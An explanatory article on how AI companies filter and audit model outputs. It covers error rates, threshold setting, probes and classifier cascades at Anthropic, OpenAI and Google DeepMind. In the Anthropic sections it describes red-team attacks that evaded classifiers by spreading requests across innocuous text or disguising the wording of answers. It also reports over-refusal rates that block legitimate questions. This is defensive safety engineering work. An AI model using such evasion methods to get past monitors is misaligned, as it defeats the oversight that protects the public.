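# Filtering AI outputs before release and auditing them afterwards: design, accuracy and reliability when the model changes

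## What filters and audits do, and the terms used to measure them

Companies that run AI services, such as chatbots and coding assistants, check their models' outputs for harmful content, and can do so before or after release. A *runtime filter* is an automatic check that can block, replace or reroute an output before the recipient gets it. A *post-hoc audit* is a review of recorded outputs after release, by software, people or both. Both usually rely on a *classifier*, a program that scores how harmful a text appears to be.

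Classifiers' mistakes are hard to manage for two reasons. Harmful outputs are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a very accurate classifier can raise many more false alarms than true ones. Companies also often replace or reconfigure their models, which leaves them with a classifier tuned on an earlier model's outputs.

### From generation to log

When a user sends a question to a chatbot, the service passes it to the model, usually with standing instructions from the company. The model generates an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The filter sits between the model and the user's screen. Its classifier scores the *exchange*, meaning the user's input and the model's output together. The service flags the exchange if the score is at or above a *threshold*, and otherwise lets the answer through.

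*A Survey on Responsible LLMs* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists three common responses when the score reaches the threshold: masking the offending words (suitable for personal data in an otherwise harmless answer, for example), generating a new answer, or refusing. The service can also hold the output for a human reviewer. In every case, it can log the input, output, score and action, and an audit starts from this log.

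Many chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so filtering "before release" does not always mean checking the whole answer before the user sees any of it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers built at the AI company Anthropic that score tokens in batches as the model produces them. A single flag blocks the rest of the answer, but the user may already have read the opening lines. Other checks wait for the complete answer, which can interfere with real-time use, as Wang and colleagues point out.

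Large services commonly run both kinds of check. Microsoft's documentation for the AI models it hosts on its Azure cloud describes a filter that runs each prompt and answer through a set of classifiers. Four of the harm categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) have four severity levels, from "safe" to "high". A separate process, which Microsoft calls abuse monitoring, looks at a customer's use of the service over time, including how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the pattern looks deliberate. Another AI model may then review a sample of the flagged material, and authorized employees review cases where the automated review's confidence is too low. If Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, usually offers a chance to fix the problem, and may remove access if the abuse continues.

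Terminology varies between papers. Wang and colleagues use "auditing" for a check that happens before release, which is a runtime filter under the definitions above. Research on human oversight tends to use the terms "synchronous" and "asynchronous" oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) defines synchronous oversight as watching a system in real time with the power to step in at once, and asynchronous oversight as periodic review of logs. The study itself looked at asynchronous oversight, in which tutors read records of students' chats with an AI system and gave structured feedback on its answers.

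### What each check can and cannot do

A filter can prevent harm because it acts before the recipient does. But it must classify every exchange in the time a user is willing to wait, which limits how large and slow its classifier can be. It also works on one exchange at a time, perhaps with the earlier part of the same conversation, and can't take the user's later requests into account.

Audits do not face the same limits on delay and computing power as real-time filters. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the company's protections against the use of its models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Some classifiers block dangerous answers in real time, while others work offline to find jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic says that the offline classifiers can outperform the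 real-time ones because they have more time and computing power available, but the report does not include a side-by-side measurement.

An audit's second advantage is that it can compare exchanges. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, give the example of a rule that a company must eventually pay any valid invoice it receives. An AI agent handling the accounts could break this rule without producing any objectionable output, and a reviewer would notice only by following the invoice through the log. Misuse can also be spread over many exchanges. Anthropic expects that someone without expertise who wanted help with a weapon would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, and some of those queries could look unremarkable on their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, adds in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report on its members'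 practices, that old logs can reveal patterns and blind spots that real-time detection missed.

An audit takes place after the output has gone out, so it cannot keep a harmful answer from the first recipient. How much this matters depends partly on the delay. OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents, which the company disclosed in March 2026, reviews a session within 30 minutes of its end, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, but an agent with access to company systems can do a lot during the session itself. An audit can still lead to a suspended account, a warning to the people affected or a better filter for later recipients. Anthropic estimates that it can often adjust its classifiers to a newly found weakness in 1 to 10 days.

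Filters and audits can share a classifier. Alamdari and colleagues observe that any real-time monitor can also serve as a log auditor, since an auditor can rerun it on successively longer stretches of the log. A company with a working filter can therefore start auditing with it, and can run an improved version over last month's traffic to look for outputs the old version let through. An auditor cannot always serve as a filter, because it may rely on evidence that arrives only after the output is released.

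### Four possible outcomes

Every exchange is either harmful or harmless under the service's policy, and the check either flags it or does not. That gives four possible outcomes, and the usual error measures are ratios calculated from the number of exchanges with each outcome.

An invented service makes the arithmetic easier to follow. All of its figures are an illustration. The service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its filter flags 95% of the harmful exchanges and 0.05% of the harmless ones, and it blocks whatever it flags. On an average day the result looks like this:

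| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged and blocked** | 95 | about 5,000 | about 5,095 |
| **Not flagged, released** | 5 | about 9,994,900 | about 9,994,905 |
| **Total** | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Five measures follow from these counts:

| Measure | Definition | In the invented service |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of all exchanges that are harmful under the stated policy | 100 / 10,000,000 = 0.001% |
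| Recall | Share of harmful exchanges that the check flags | 95 / 100 = 95% |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless exchanges that the check flags | 5,000 / 9,999,900 ≈ 0.05% |
| Precision | Share of flagged exchanges that are harmful | 95 / 5,095 ≈ 1.9% |
| Flag rate | Share of all exchanges flagged, rightly or wrongly | 5,095 / 10,000,000 ≈ 0.051% |

The precision figure surprises most people who meet it for the first time. The filter catches nearly everything it should and is wrong about only one harmless exchange in 2,000, yet more than 98% of the outputs it blocks are harmless. The reason is that there are about 100,000 harmless exchanges for every harmful one, so a tiny error rate on the large group produces more flags than a high success rate on the small group. The general formula is:

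precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence appears in this formula, so precision depends on the traffic as much as on the classifier. If developers tested the same filter on a collection in which half the exchanges were harmful, they would measure a precision of about 99.9%, but they would learn very little from this about what happens in service. Recall and the false positive rate don't depend on prevalence, because each is calculated from a single column of the first table. Developers can therefore measure them separately, on a set of harmful examples and a set of harmless ones, without reproducing the mixture found in real traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, uses benign datasets to measure false positives and attack datasets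 to measure misses.

Overall accuracy, the share of exchanges that a check sorts correctly, is close to useless here. The invented filter is about 99.95% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate, because it would be wrong only about the 100 harmful exchanges.

Whether a precision of 1.9% is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged exchanges. If the filter blocks them automatically, false alarms leave about 5,000 legitimate questions unanswered each day. If the flagged exchanges go to human auditors instead, users still get their answers, but the auditors read about 54 exchanges for every harmful one they find.

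The false positive rate of 0.05% is close to that of at least one real system. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final classifier on live traffic to the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, in a *shadow deployment*, which records a classifier's verdicts without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries. This flag rate also counts correct flags, but when harmful exchanges are very rare, it is almost the same as the false positive rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a higher figure for Anthropic's previous system, which raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. The comparison is rough because one figure counts queries and the other counts conversations, but a false positive rate of 0.38% would block about 38,000 harmless outputs a day in the invented service.

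All of these measures also depend on the policy that defines "harmful". Under Microsoft's severity levels, for example, a company that objects only to "high" severity violence will count fewer harmful exchanges than one that also objects to "medium", even if both have identical traffic and classifiers. The companies' prevalence, recall and precision will differ too.

### Scores, thresholds and calibration

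The invented filter bases each verdict on a score, and a simple model of the scores reproduces its error rates. Suppose the scores of harmless exchanges follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0, and the scores of harmful exchanges follow another with mean 4.93. Both have a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 3.29.

A harmless exchange is then flagged only if it scores at least 3.29 standard deviations above the average harmless score, which happens about 0.05% of the time if scores are normally distributed. The threshold is also 1.64 standard deviations below the average harmful score, so about 5% of harmful outputs score below it. These are the 5 harmful outputs that the service releases each day.

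The two curves overlap, so no threshold separates the groups perfectly. Raising the threshold would block fewer harmless outputs but release more harmful ones, and lowering it would do the opposite. The Frontier Model Forum describes this tradeoff as inherent to detection systems and notes that those with high recall often refuse harmless queries.

A score of 3.29 gives an exchange's position on a scale, not the probability that it is harmful. Some classifiers do output probabilities, and *calibration* is the agreement between those probabilities and the observed frequencies. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 10% of the exchanges to which it assigns a 10% probability of harm are harmful. In the invented service, only about 6 in 10,000 exchanges that score exactly 3.29 are harmful, and the probability reaches 50% at a score of about 4.80. A calibrated classifier would therefore report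 a probability of about 0.06% at the threshold, and the service would still block the output.

Engineers also use "calibrate" to mean choosing the threshold that produces a target rate. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, calibrated their classifiers to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. A classifier calibrated this way can still give badly wrong probabilities.

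The two-curve model has some support. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), which deals with AI systems that interfere with the measurements people use to check them, fitted two normal curves to the scores from one dataset to set a threshold. The aim was to let through 5% of the tampered cases, and the two detectors tested let through 3.8% and 3.5%. But the paper warns that real data may be more varied, with several clusters of scores inside each category.

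A chatbot's exchanges could form such clusters. Harmful exchanges include blunt requests and requests disguised as riddles, and the disguised ones may score much lower. Among harmless exchanges, a chemistry student's homework probably scores higher than a recipe. Cunningham and colleagues found something similar with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes). The probe flagged benign scientific requests at a higher rate than the separate classifiers they compared it with. A false positive rate of 0.05% depends entirely on the highest-scoring harmless exchanges, so a modest cluster of unusual but innocent questions could double it.

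These error rates depend on both the classifier and the outputs it scores. If a company puts a new model behind an unchanged filter, the scores of harmful and harmless exchanges can shift, and recall and the false positive rate can change as a result.

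## Building a filter that checks outputs before release

A filter's recall and false positive rate depend partly on choices its designers make long before they set a threshold. They decide what the filter takes as input, what kind of classifier it uses, when it classifies an output, and whether it combines several classifiers. Anthropic has described its own choices in unusual detail, first in *Constitutional Classifiers* and a year later in Cunningham and colleagues' account of its successor.

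### What the filter reads

The simplest filter reads only the user's input. It can stop a request before the model uses any computing power on an answer, but it can't check the answer itself. Many questions about chemistry or computer security could lead to either a harmless explanation or a dangerous one. A filter that reads only the output misses the context of the question, without which an answer such as "yes, but double the quantity" means little.

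Anthropic's 2025 system used one classifier to read the input and another to read the output as the model produced it. Either could block the exchange. Anthropic tested an early version on a sample of prompts from *red-teamers*, people who try to break a system so that its owners can fix it. With only its ordinary safety training, the model gave a harmful answer to about 14% of these prompts. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%.

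That early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it unusable as a product. The figures people usually quote come from a later version that covered only chemical weapons. It increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. It blocked 95% of the attacks in an automated test, compared with 14% for the model alone.

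Cunningham and colleagues then found attacks that got past both classifiers. Attackers spread a request across harmless-looking text, or had the model word its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who had not read the question. Such disguises tend to make the model less capable. On a set of graduate-level science questions, one cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%. The researchers were still concerned because the difference between the two results suggests that attackers could find a disguise that weakens the model less.

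The solution was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the input first and then reads each new part of the output together with everything before it. It needed no special training, because Anthropic's existing input classifier also worked well when it read the output. Red-teamers found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as with the older design, although this comparison rests on 13 weaknesses found in the older design and only 2 in the new one. The exchange classifier also cost 50% more to run, because a larger model was reading the outputs.

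Models that use tools exchange text with other software as well as with the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the model, describes a filter that scans user messages, calls to external tools and the final output.

A filter can also read the guarded model's activations instead of its text. The model already computes these as it writes, so obtaining them takes almost no extra compute. But this requires access to the model's internals, so a business that rents a closed model from another company has to work with text.

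### From word lists to probes

Word rules are the oldest kind of filter, and some recent systems still include them. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes Guard, a filter built for a family of Polish language models. One part blocks slurs, common jailbreak phrases and other banned expressions. Another replaces personal data, such as names, phone numbers and national identity numbers, with placeholders. Rules work well for phone numbers, which have a predictable form, but badly for most other harms, because a history essay may quote a slur and dangerous instructions may contain no banned word.

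Guard therefore also uses *fine-tuned* classifiers, which are existing language models with extra training on labelled examples. Its classifier for harmful content was trained on about 683,000 texts, half of them harmful. On a separate test set, it had a recall of 93.6% and a precision of 91.3%. About half of the test texts were harmful too, so these results imply a false positive rate of about 9%. At that rate, the invented service from the previous section would block about 900,000 harmless answers a day. To filter traffic in which harm is that rare, the classifier would need a much higher threshold and would lose some of its recall.

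Anthropic's classifiers are also fine-tuned language models, but most of their training examples are synthetic. The researchers first wrote a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then wrote questions in each category, along with harmless and harmful answers. To vary the examples, the researchers translated and paraphrased them, applied known jailbreaks to them, and had a model invent new attacks. They also added harmless texts from outside contractors to reduce false positives. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate a new training set.

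A *prompted* language model needs no training. The designers write the policy into its instructions and ask it whether an exchange breaks the policy, so they can change the policy in minutes. However, this kind of filter is expensive to run, because a model that can apply a written policy well is usually large. Anthropic compared its fine-tuned classifiers with three prompted versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet: one with plain instructions, one that also had to reason step by step, and one with 32 worked examples. The fine-tuned classifiers blocked more attacks, refused less ordinary traffic and cost less. Part of the saving came from building them on a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

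Changing the prompt may not improve a prompted classifier. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, tested eight alternative prompts for its classifier and found no significant improvement. The classifier also returned a verdict without a score, so the researchers had no threshold to adjust.

Probes are by far the cheapest option. A *linear* probe multiplies each number in a token's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results:

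z = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The result z is a *logit*, a score that can take any value. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts it into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 50%, 3 becomes about 95% and −4 becomes about 2%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an openly available Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

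The researchers tested a probe of this kind on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used in training. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than a very small separate classifier and almost as well as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. It did worse when it read fewer layers.

A probe produces a score for every token, so designers also need a rule for combining the scores into one. Averaging is simple, but a short harmful passage can have little effect on the average of a long, otherwise harmless text. Google DeepMind's "MultiMax" probe scores each token in several learned ways, takes the highest value for each way, and adds these values. Another Google DeepMind probe computes weighted averages over stretches of 10 tokens and keeps the highest. The researchers designed both to handle long inputs, on which their simpler probes did poorly.

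### Deciding before the answer is finished

A classifier has the most information after the model has finished its answer. In one mode, Guard holds back the complete answer and runs all its checks. If one fails, Guard has the model revise the offending passage, then checks the revision before the user receives anything. The user has to wait until these steps finish.

In Guard's other mode, the filter holds back one sentence at a time and releases each one that passes. If a later sentence fails, Guard stops the answer and shows a refusal message. It can't send the answer back for revision at that point, because the user has already read the beginning.

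If OpenAI has detected malicious use by an end user of a product built on GPT-5, it may withhold the model's output from that person until its monitoring system has cleared it. In other cases, it may run the monitoring while the model is writing and interrupt the answer if necessary.

A single flag from Anthropic's output classifiers is enough to end an answer, provided the surrounding software acts on it immediately. During the 2025 tests, one red-teamer appeared to have beaten the system completely, but Anthropic traced the result to a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

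Training a classifier to judge unfinished answers is also difficult, because each training example has a single label for the complete exchange. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory safety, but only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. The "harmful" label on that answer applies to all of its tokens, including those in the opening paragraph. Standard training would push the classifier toward a 50% probability of harm for the shared paragraph, since half of the answers that begin this way are harmful. Scores that high on harmless text could stop many legitimate answers early.

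Anthropic's 2025 classifier predicted at every token whether the full answer would turn out to be harmful. Over the first three quarters of training, the researchers gradually replaced each token's own probability with the highest probability so far:

p(t) = (1 − ω) × σ(z(t)) + ω × (highest σ(z) up to token t)

During training, the researchers gradually raised ω, the weight on the highest value so far, from 0 to 1. The highest value so far describes streaming better, since a filter that has stopped an answer cannot take the decision back. They phased it in because using it means that training adjusts only the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable.

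Cunningham and colleagues used two different techniques for their probe. The first, *logit smoothing*, averages the logits of the last M tokens:

z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t − 1) + … + z(t − M + 1)] / M

With M set to 16, the probe averages the logits of 16 consecutive tokens. If 15 of them have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 12, the average is −3, which is well below any sensible threshold. The probe therefore gives a high score only when the evidence of harm persists over several tokens. In deployment, the probe uses an exponential moving average instead. This blends each new logit into a running average, so the system stores one number rather than the last 16 logits.

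The second technique changes the *loss*, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. The ordinary loss at one position is −log σ(z̄) if the exchange is harmful and −log(1 − σ(z̄)) if it is harmless. The researchers gave each position a weight that grows with its score:

loss = sum over t of w(t) × (ordinary loss at t)

w(t) = e^(z̄(t)/τ) / (sum over all positions s of e^(z̄(s)/τ))

This is a *softmax* weighting, so the weights add up to 1. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores. A very large τ would weight all positions almost equally. The researchers used τ = 1.

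Suppose a harmful answer opens with 100 harmless positions with a smoothed logit of −4, followed by 10 positions with a smoothed logit of 3. With equal weights, the average loss is about 3.66, and nearly all of it comes from the opening, so training would wrongly raise the opening's scores. With softmax weights, the opening has less than 1% of the total weight and the loss falls to about 0.08, so training barely changes the opening's scores.

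Now suppose the same scores belong to a harmless answer, so the last 10 positions are false alarms. The loss is about 0.29 with equal weights and about 3.0 with softmax weights. Softmax weighting therefore penalizes these false alarms much more heavily during training, which is appropriate if a single flag can cut off a legitimate answer.

In the researchers' tests, each technique reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. The combination also did better than the 2025 method applied to the probe. Smoothing over many more than 16 tokens made the probe worse.

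### Combining classifiers

Running a large classifier on every exchange is wasteful if nearly all of the traffic is harmless. A *cascade* runs a lightweight classifier on everything and passes only suspicious cases to one that needs more computing power. The first classifier can have a high false positive rate, because its false alarms use some extra computing power but don't block anyone's answer. Its misses are more serious, since a harmful exchange that gets past the first stage never reaches the second.

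The average cost of checking an exchange is:

cost of first stage + (share escalated × cost of second stage)

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade averages about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, partly because its second stage was a newer classifier, which alone reduced compute by a factor of three.

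The first stage accounted for about 77% of what remained, so the obvious next step was to make it cheaper. In their final system, a linear probe reads every exchange, and a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads only those that the probe finds suspicious. The second classifier does not overrule the probe. The system combines their logits:

z(final) = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

Combining two classifiers helps only if they tend to make different mistakes. If both miss the same harmful exchanges, an average of their scores will miss them too. The researchers compared how different classifiers ranked the same set of red-team exchanges from least to most harmful. The rankings from the probe and the Haiku classifier were less alike than those from two separate text classifiers. They concluded that the probe picks up signals that the text classifiers do not, even though all were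 trained on the same kind of data.

The accuracy results support this. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier let through far fewer attacks than either did alone, while adding a second text classifier to the Haiku one brought only a modest gain. One weakness in the comparison is that the researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges they used to measure the results. This probably mattered little for the probe, since equal weighting did nearly as well as the best weighting.

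### What the 2026 system costs and how much it refuses

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, starting with their own version of the 2025 design. They counted an attack as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of live queries refused |
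|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system: probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system used about an eighth as much compute as the earlier cascade and less than a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier. The table gives compute relative to the older design, not to the guarded model. If the older design added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model, as the original did in 2025, the final system would add about 0.8%.

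The figures for weaknesses are much less certain, because they rest on only 1 to 13 discoveries per system. The refusal figures do not improve steadily either, since the final system refused more queries than either the exchange classifier or the first cascade. Some of the changes that saved computing power may therefore have made it refuse more legitimate questions.

The 0.050% in the table comes from the month-long shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which therefore cleared about 99% of what it received. At the same escalation rate, the invented service would send about 550,000 exchanges a day to its second stage to block about 5,095.

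The table lists a refusal rate of 0.073% for the older design, but the 2025 paper reported 0.38%. Cunningham and colleagues cite the higher figure when they describe how far refusals have fallen, and they do not explain the difference. Their description of the methods suggests that the two numbers come from different systems with different thresholds.

The 0.073% figure is for a new version of the older design, which the researchers built for the comparison. They set its thresholds using the 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat mentioned earlier. The 2025 limits were much looser, allowing that system to refuse up to 0.5% more of WildChat's multi-turn conversations than an unguarded model did, and up to 5% of the single-turn ones. A system allowed to refuse more in testing will usually refuse more in service.

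The 2025 figure is also a rate per conversation, while the later one is a rate per query, measured during the system's first week on live traffic. A rate per conversation will tend to be higher because a conversation can contain many queries, and any of them could trigger a refusal. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, the true increase was probably between 0.2% and 0.55%.

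The 0.38% system covered only chemical weapons, while the later version also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This makes the drop to 0.073% harder to explain, because Anthropic's 2025 figures suggest that broader coverage raises refusals. A system with the same improvements but the wider scope refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. The stricter thresholds are therefore the most likely explanation for the drop.

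In a like-for-like comparison, the new design cut refusals by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Comparing 0.38% with 0.05% overstates its effect, because it suggests a cut by a factor of more than seven.

### Cascades at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI also used a cascade to stop GPT-5 from helping people make biological weapons. Its first stage is a fast classifier that only determines whether the text relates to biology, whereas Anthropic's probe looks for signs of harm or an attack. If the text does relate to biology, it goes to a *reasoning monitor*, a language model that works through the case and then assigns the answer to a category in OpenAI's list of biological threats, such as help with making a weapon or general scientific explanation. OpenAI ran this system on all traffic to GPT-5's main reasoning version.

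The first stage can be simple because recognizing a topic is easier than recognizing harm. However, it also sends harmless biology homework to the monitor, the expensive second stage. A service with many scientists as users could have to run the monitor on a large share of its traffic.

OpenAI published separate test results for the two stages, originally obtained for an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. The topic classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%, so 4% of the biology-related conversations would never have reached the monitor. The monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%. OpenAI deliberately made the monitor's test hard by including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and cases on the border between permitted and forbidden content. Neither precision figure can be used to predict what share of flags on live traffic would be correct, because the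 mix of test cases was very different from ordinary use. OpenAI acknowledges that it favored recall and that the filter will sometimes block safe uses.

Google DeepMind's cascade uses a probe first and a prompted language model second, with two thresholds on the probe's score:

- At or below the lower threshold, the system accepts the exchange as harmless.
- At or above the upper threshold, the system flags the exchange.
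- Between the two, the language model gives the verdict.

The probe can therefore flag a case on its own, which the probe in Anthropic's final system cannot do. In uncertain cases, the language model's verdict replaces the probe's score, whereas Anthropic's system averages the two. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more cases to the language model and raises the cost.

The researchers tested this design on requests for help with cyberattacks. On a measure that penalized false alarms most heavily, a cascade of a probe and the model Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about 1/50 of the cost. They also report a version that consulted Flash in about 8% of cases and had a lower error rate than either the probe or Flash alone. The two results probably come from different settings of the cascade, because consulting Flash on 8% of cases of average length would cost about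 1/12 as much as using it every time, rather than 1/50. The researchers warn that the error rates are highly uncertain.

The bigger limitation for anyone building an output filter is that the study tested only inputs. Its classifiers read a complete request and gave one verdict, so the researchers did not have to judge unfinished answers. They name outputs as an important subject for future work. The results are good evidence that a probe can eliminate most of the work a language model would otherwise do, but they do not show how often the same cascade would interrupt a harmless answer.

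### Filters on models released in 2026

OpenAI has since started to use activations as well. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes its preparations to release the model Astra, OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with an earlier model, GPT-5.6, to detect cyberattack requests. The classifiers work alongside the model's training to refuse such requests and a separate offline process that looks for misuse.

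Anthropic now reroutes some flagged requests instead of refusing them. The *Claude Fable 5* system card (2026) describes classifiers that detect cybersecurity work and pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. As a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, although its underlying model is much more capable. Rerouting makes a false positive less disruptive for the user, who still gets an answer from the weaker model. Rerouting works only if the older model is safe enough to answer requests that the newer one should not.

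Anthropic appears to have kept the two-stage design for Claude Opus 5. NeuralTrust, which sells security software for AI systems, reports that a probe screens all traffic for cybersecurity misuse and escalates flagged conversations to a trained language model classifier. NeuralTrust has a commercial interest in this kind of architecture, but its description matches the system that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The company also reports that the filter lets users look for security flaws in source code but blocks the same work on compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need it. Customers who do legitimate security research can apply to Anthropic to have some of these blocks lifted.

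## Setting the threshold at which a filter blocks

Lowering a filter's threshold stops more harmful answers but also blocks more legitimate ones. The best setting depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other, which depends on what the service does with an exchange after flagging it.

### The cost rule

Suppose a calibrated classifier gives an exchange a probability p of being harmful. Blocking it is a mistake if the exchange is harmless, which has probability 1 − p. Releasing it is a mistake if the exchange is harmful, which has probability p. Let B be the cost of blocking a harmless exchange and R the cost of releasing a harmful one. On average, blocking costs (1 − p) × B and releasing costs p × R, so blocking is the cheaper choice when:

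p / (1 − p) > B / R

If releasing a harmful output is nine times as bad as wrongly blocking a harmless one, the service should block an output whenever the odds that it is harmful exceed 1/9, which means a probability above 10%.

In the invented service, a harmful exchange is about 58 times as likely as a harmless one to score 3.29, the current threshold. But there are about 100,000 harmless exchanges for every harmful one, so the odds of harm at that score are only about 58/100,000, or 0.00058. By blocking there, the company is treating one harmful release as about 1,700 times as costly as one wrongful block. Other cost ratios lead to other thresholds:

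| Cost of a harmful release, in wrongful blocks | Threshold | Harmless exchanges blocked per day | Harmful exchanges released per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.87 | about 550 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 3.40 | about 3,400 | 6 |
| 1,700 | 3.29 | about 5,000 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2.93 | about 17,000 | 2 |

The ratio of 1,700 in the cost rule applies to exchanges right at the threshold, where harm is much rarer than among blocked exchanges overall. Lowering the threshold from 3.40 to 3.29 blocks about 1,600 more harmless exchanges a day and stops about one more harmful one. The average over everything the filter blocks is only about 53 harmless exchanges for each harmful one, because it includes many harmful exchanges that score far above the threshold.

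The rule also requires probabilities that are correct for live traffic. If developers trained the invented classifier on examples that were half harmful, it would give a probability of about 98% at a score of 3.29, when the true probability in live traffic is about 0.06%. They could correct this by multiplying the odds by the ratio of harmful to harmless exchanges in live traffic.

Many developers set a limit on false positives instead of estimating how bad each kind of error is. Anthropic did this for *Constitutional Classifiers*, choosing the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within its refusal limits. This is easier than estimating the harm of helping someone make a chemical weapon, but a limit still implies how many times worse a harmful release is than a wrongful block, and that number depends on how common harmful exchanges are. If they became ten times as common in the invented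 service, keeping the threshold at 3.29 would mean treating a harmful release as only 170 times as bad as a wrongful block.

### Google DeepMind's error weights

Google DeepMind published the weights it used to choose thresholds for its cyberattack probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, false positives on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on benign security questions 2. The security questions superficially resemble attacks. One, for example, asks how hackers carried out the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The overall error is a weighted average:

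(50 × false positive rate on ordinary traffic + 5 × share of attacks missed + 2 × false positive rate on security questions) / 57

It would be easy to conclude that the researchers consider a wrongful block ten times as bad as a missed attack. But the weights multiply error rates, not numbers of errors. In the invented service, one percentage point of the harmless exchanges is about 100,000 a day, while one percentage point of the harmful exchanges is a single exchange. If 100,000 wrongful blocks count ten times as much as one missed attack, each missed attack counts as much as 10,000 wrongful blocks. In general:

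R / B = (5 / 50) × (1 − prevalence) / prevalence

At a prevalence of 1%, the same weights would make a missed attack count only about ten times as much as a wrongful block. A company that copied DeepMind's weights without considering its own traffic could therefore end up with very different priorities.

The researchers first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, which would imply a ratio of about 2,000 in the invented service. They raised the weight to 5 because their classifiers were missing too many attacks. With the new weights, the probe they selected missed 8.6% of short attack prompts instead of 16.7%, but its false positive rate on short, ordinary prompts rose from 0.21% to 0.7%.

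The weight of 2 had no effect on the thresholds, because the data used to set them contained no benign security questions. It affected only the comparison of the finished classifiers on separate test data. On that data, the selected probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of single security questions and 11.5% of longer security conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a prompted classifier, wrongly flagged 14.1% and 19.7%. Flash still had the lowest overall error in the main comparison, at 2.04%, because false alarms on security questions had so little weight in that figure.

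The researchers accept occasional false alarms on these questions. That is reasonable for a general chatbot, but a company whose customers are mostly security engineers would need to give those false alarms much more weight.

### False positives by subject

A classifier's false positive rate can vary widely with the material it is tested on. Anthropic's 2025 chemical weapons classifiers increased refusals on general traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. But in Anthropic's tests on harmless chemistry questions, they wrongly flagged 1.50% of those from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

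The researchers also tested 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, because exam questions are not typical chatbot traffic. The model itself refused 3.6% of the conversations, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals measured on general traffic.

The researchers' explanation is that the classifier may lack the expertise to tell advanced but harmless chemistry from dangerous chemistry. Larger classifiers generally had fewer false positives on both exams at the same attack detection rate, which supports this explanation.

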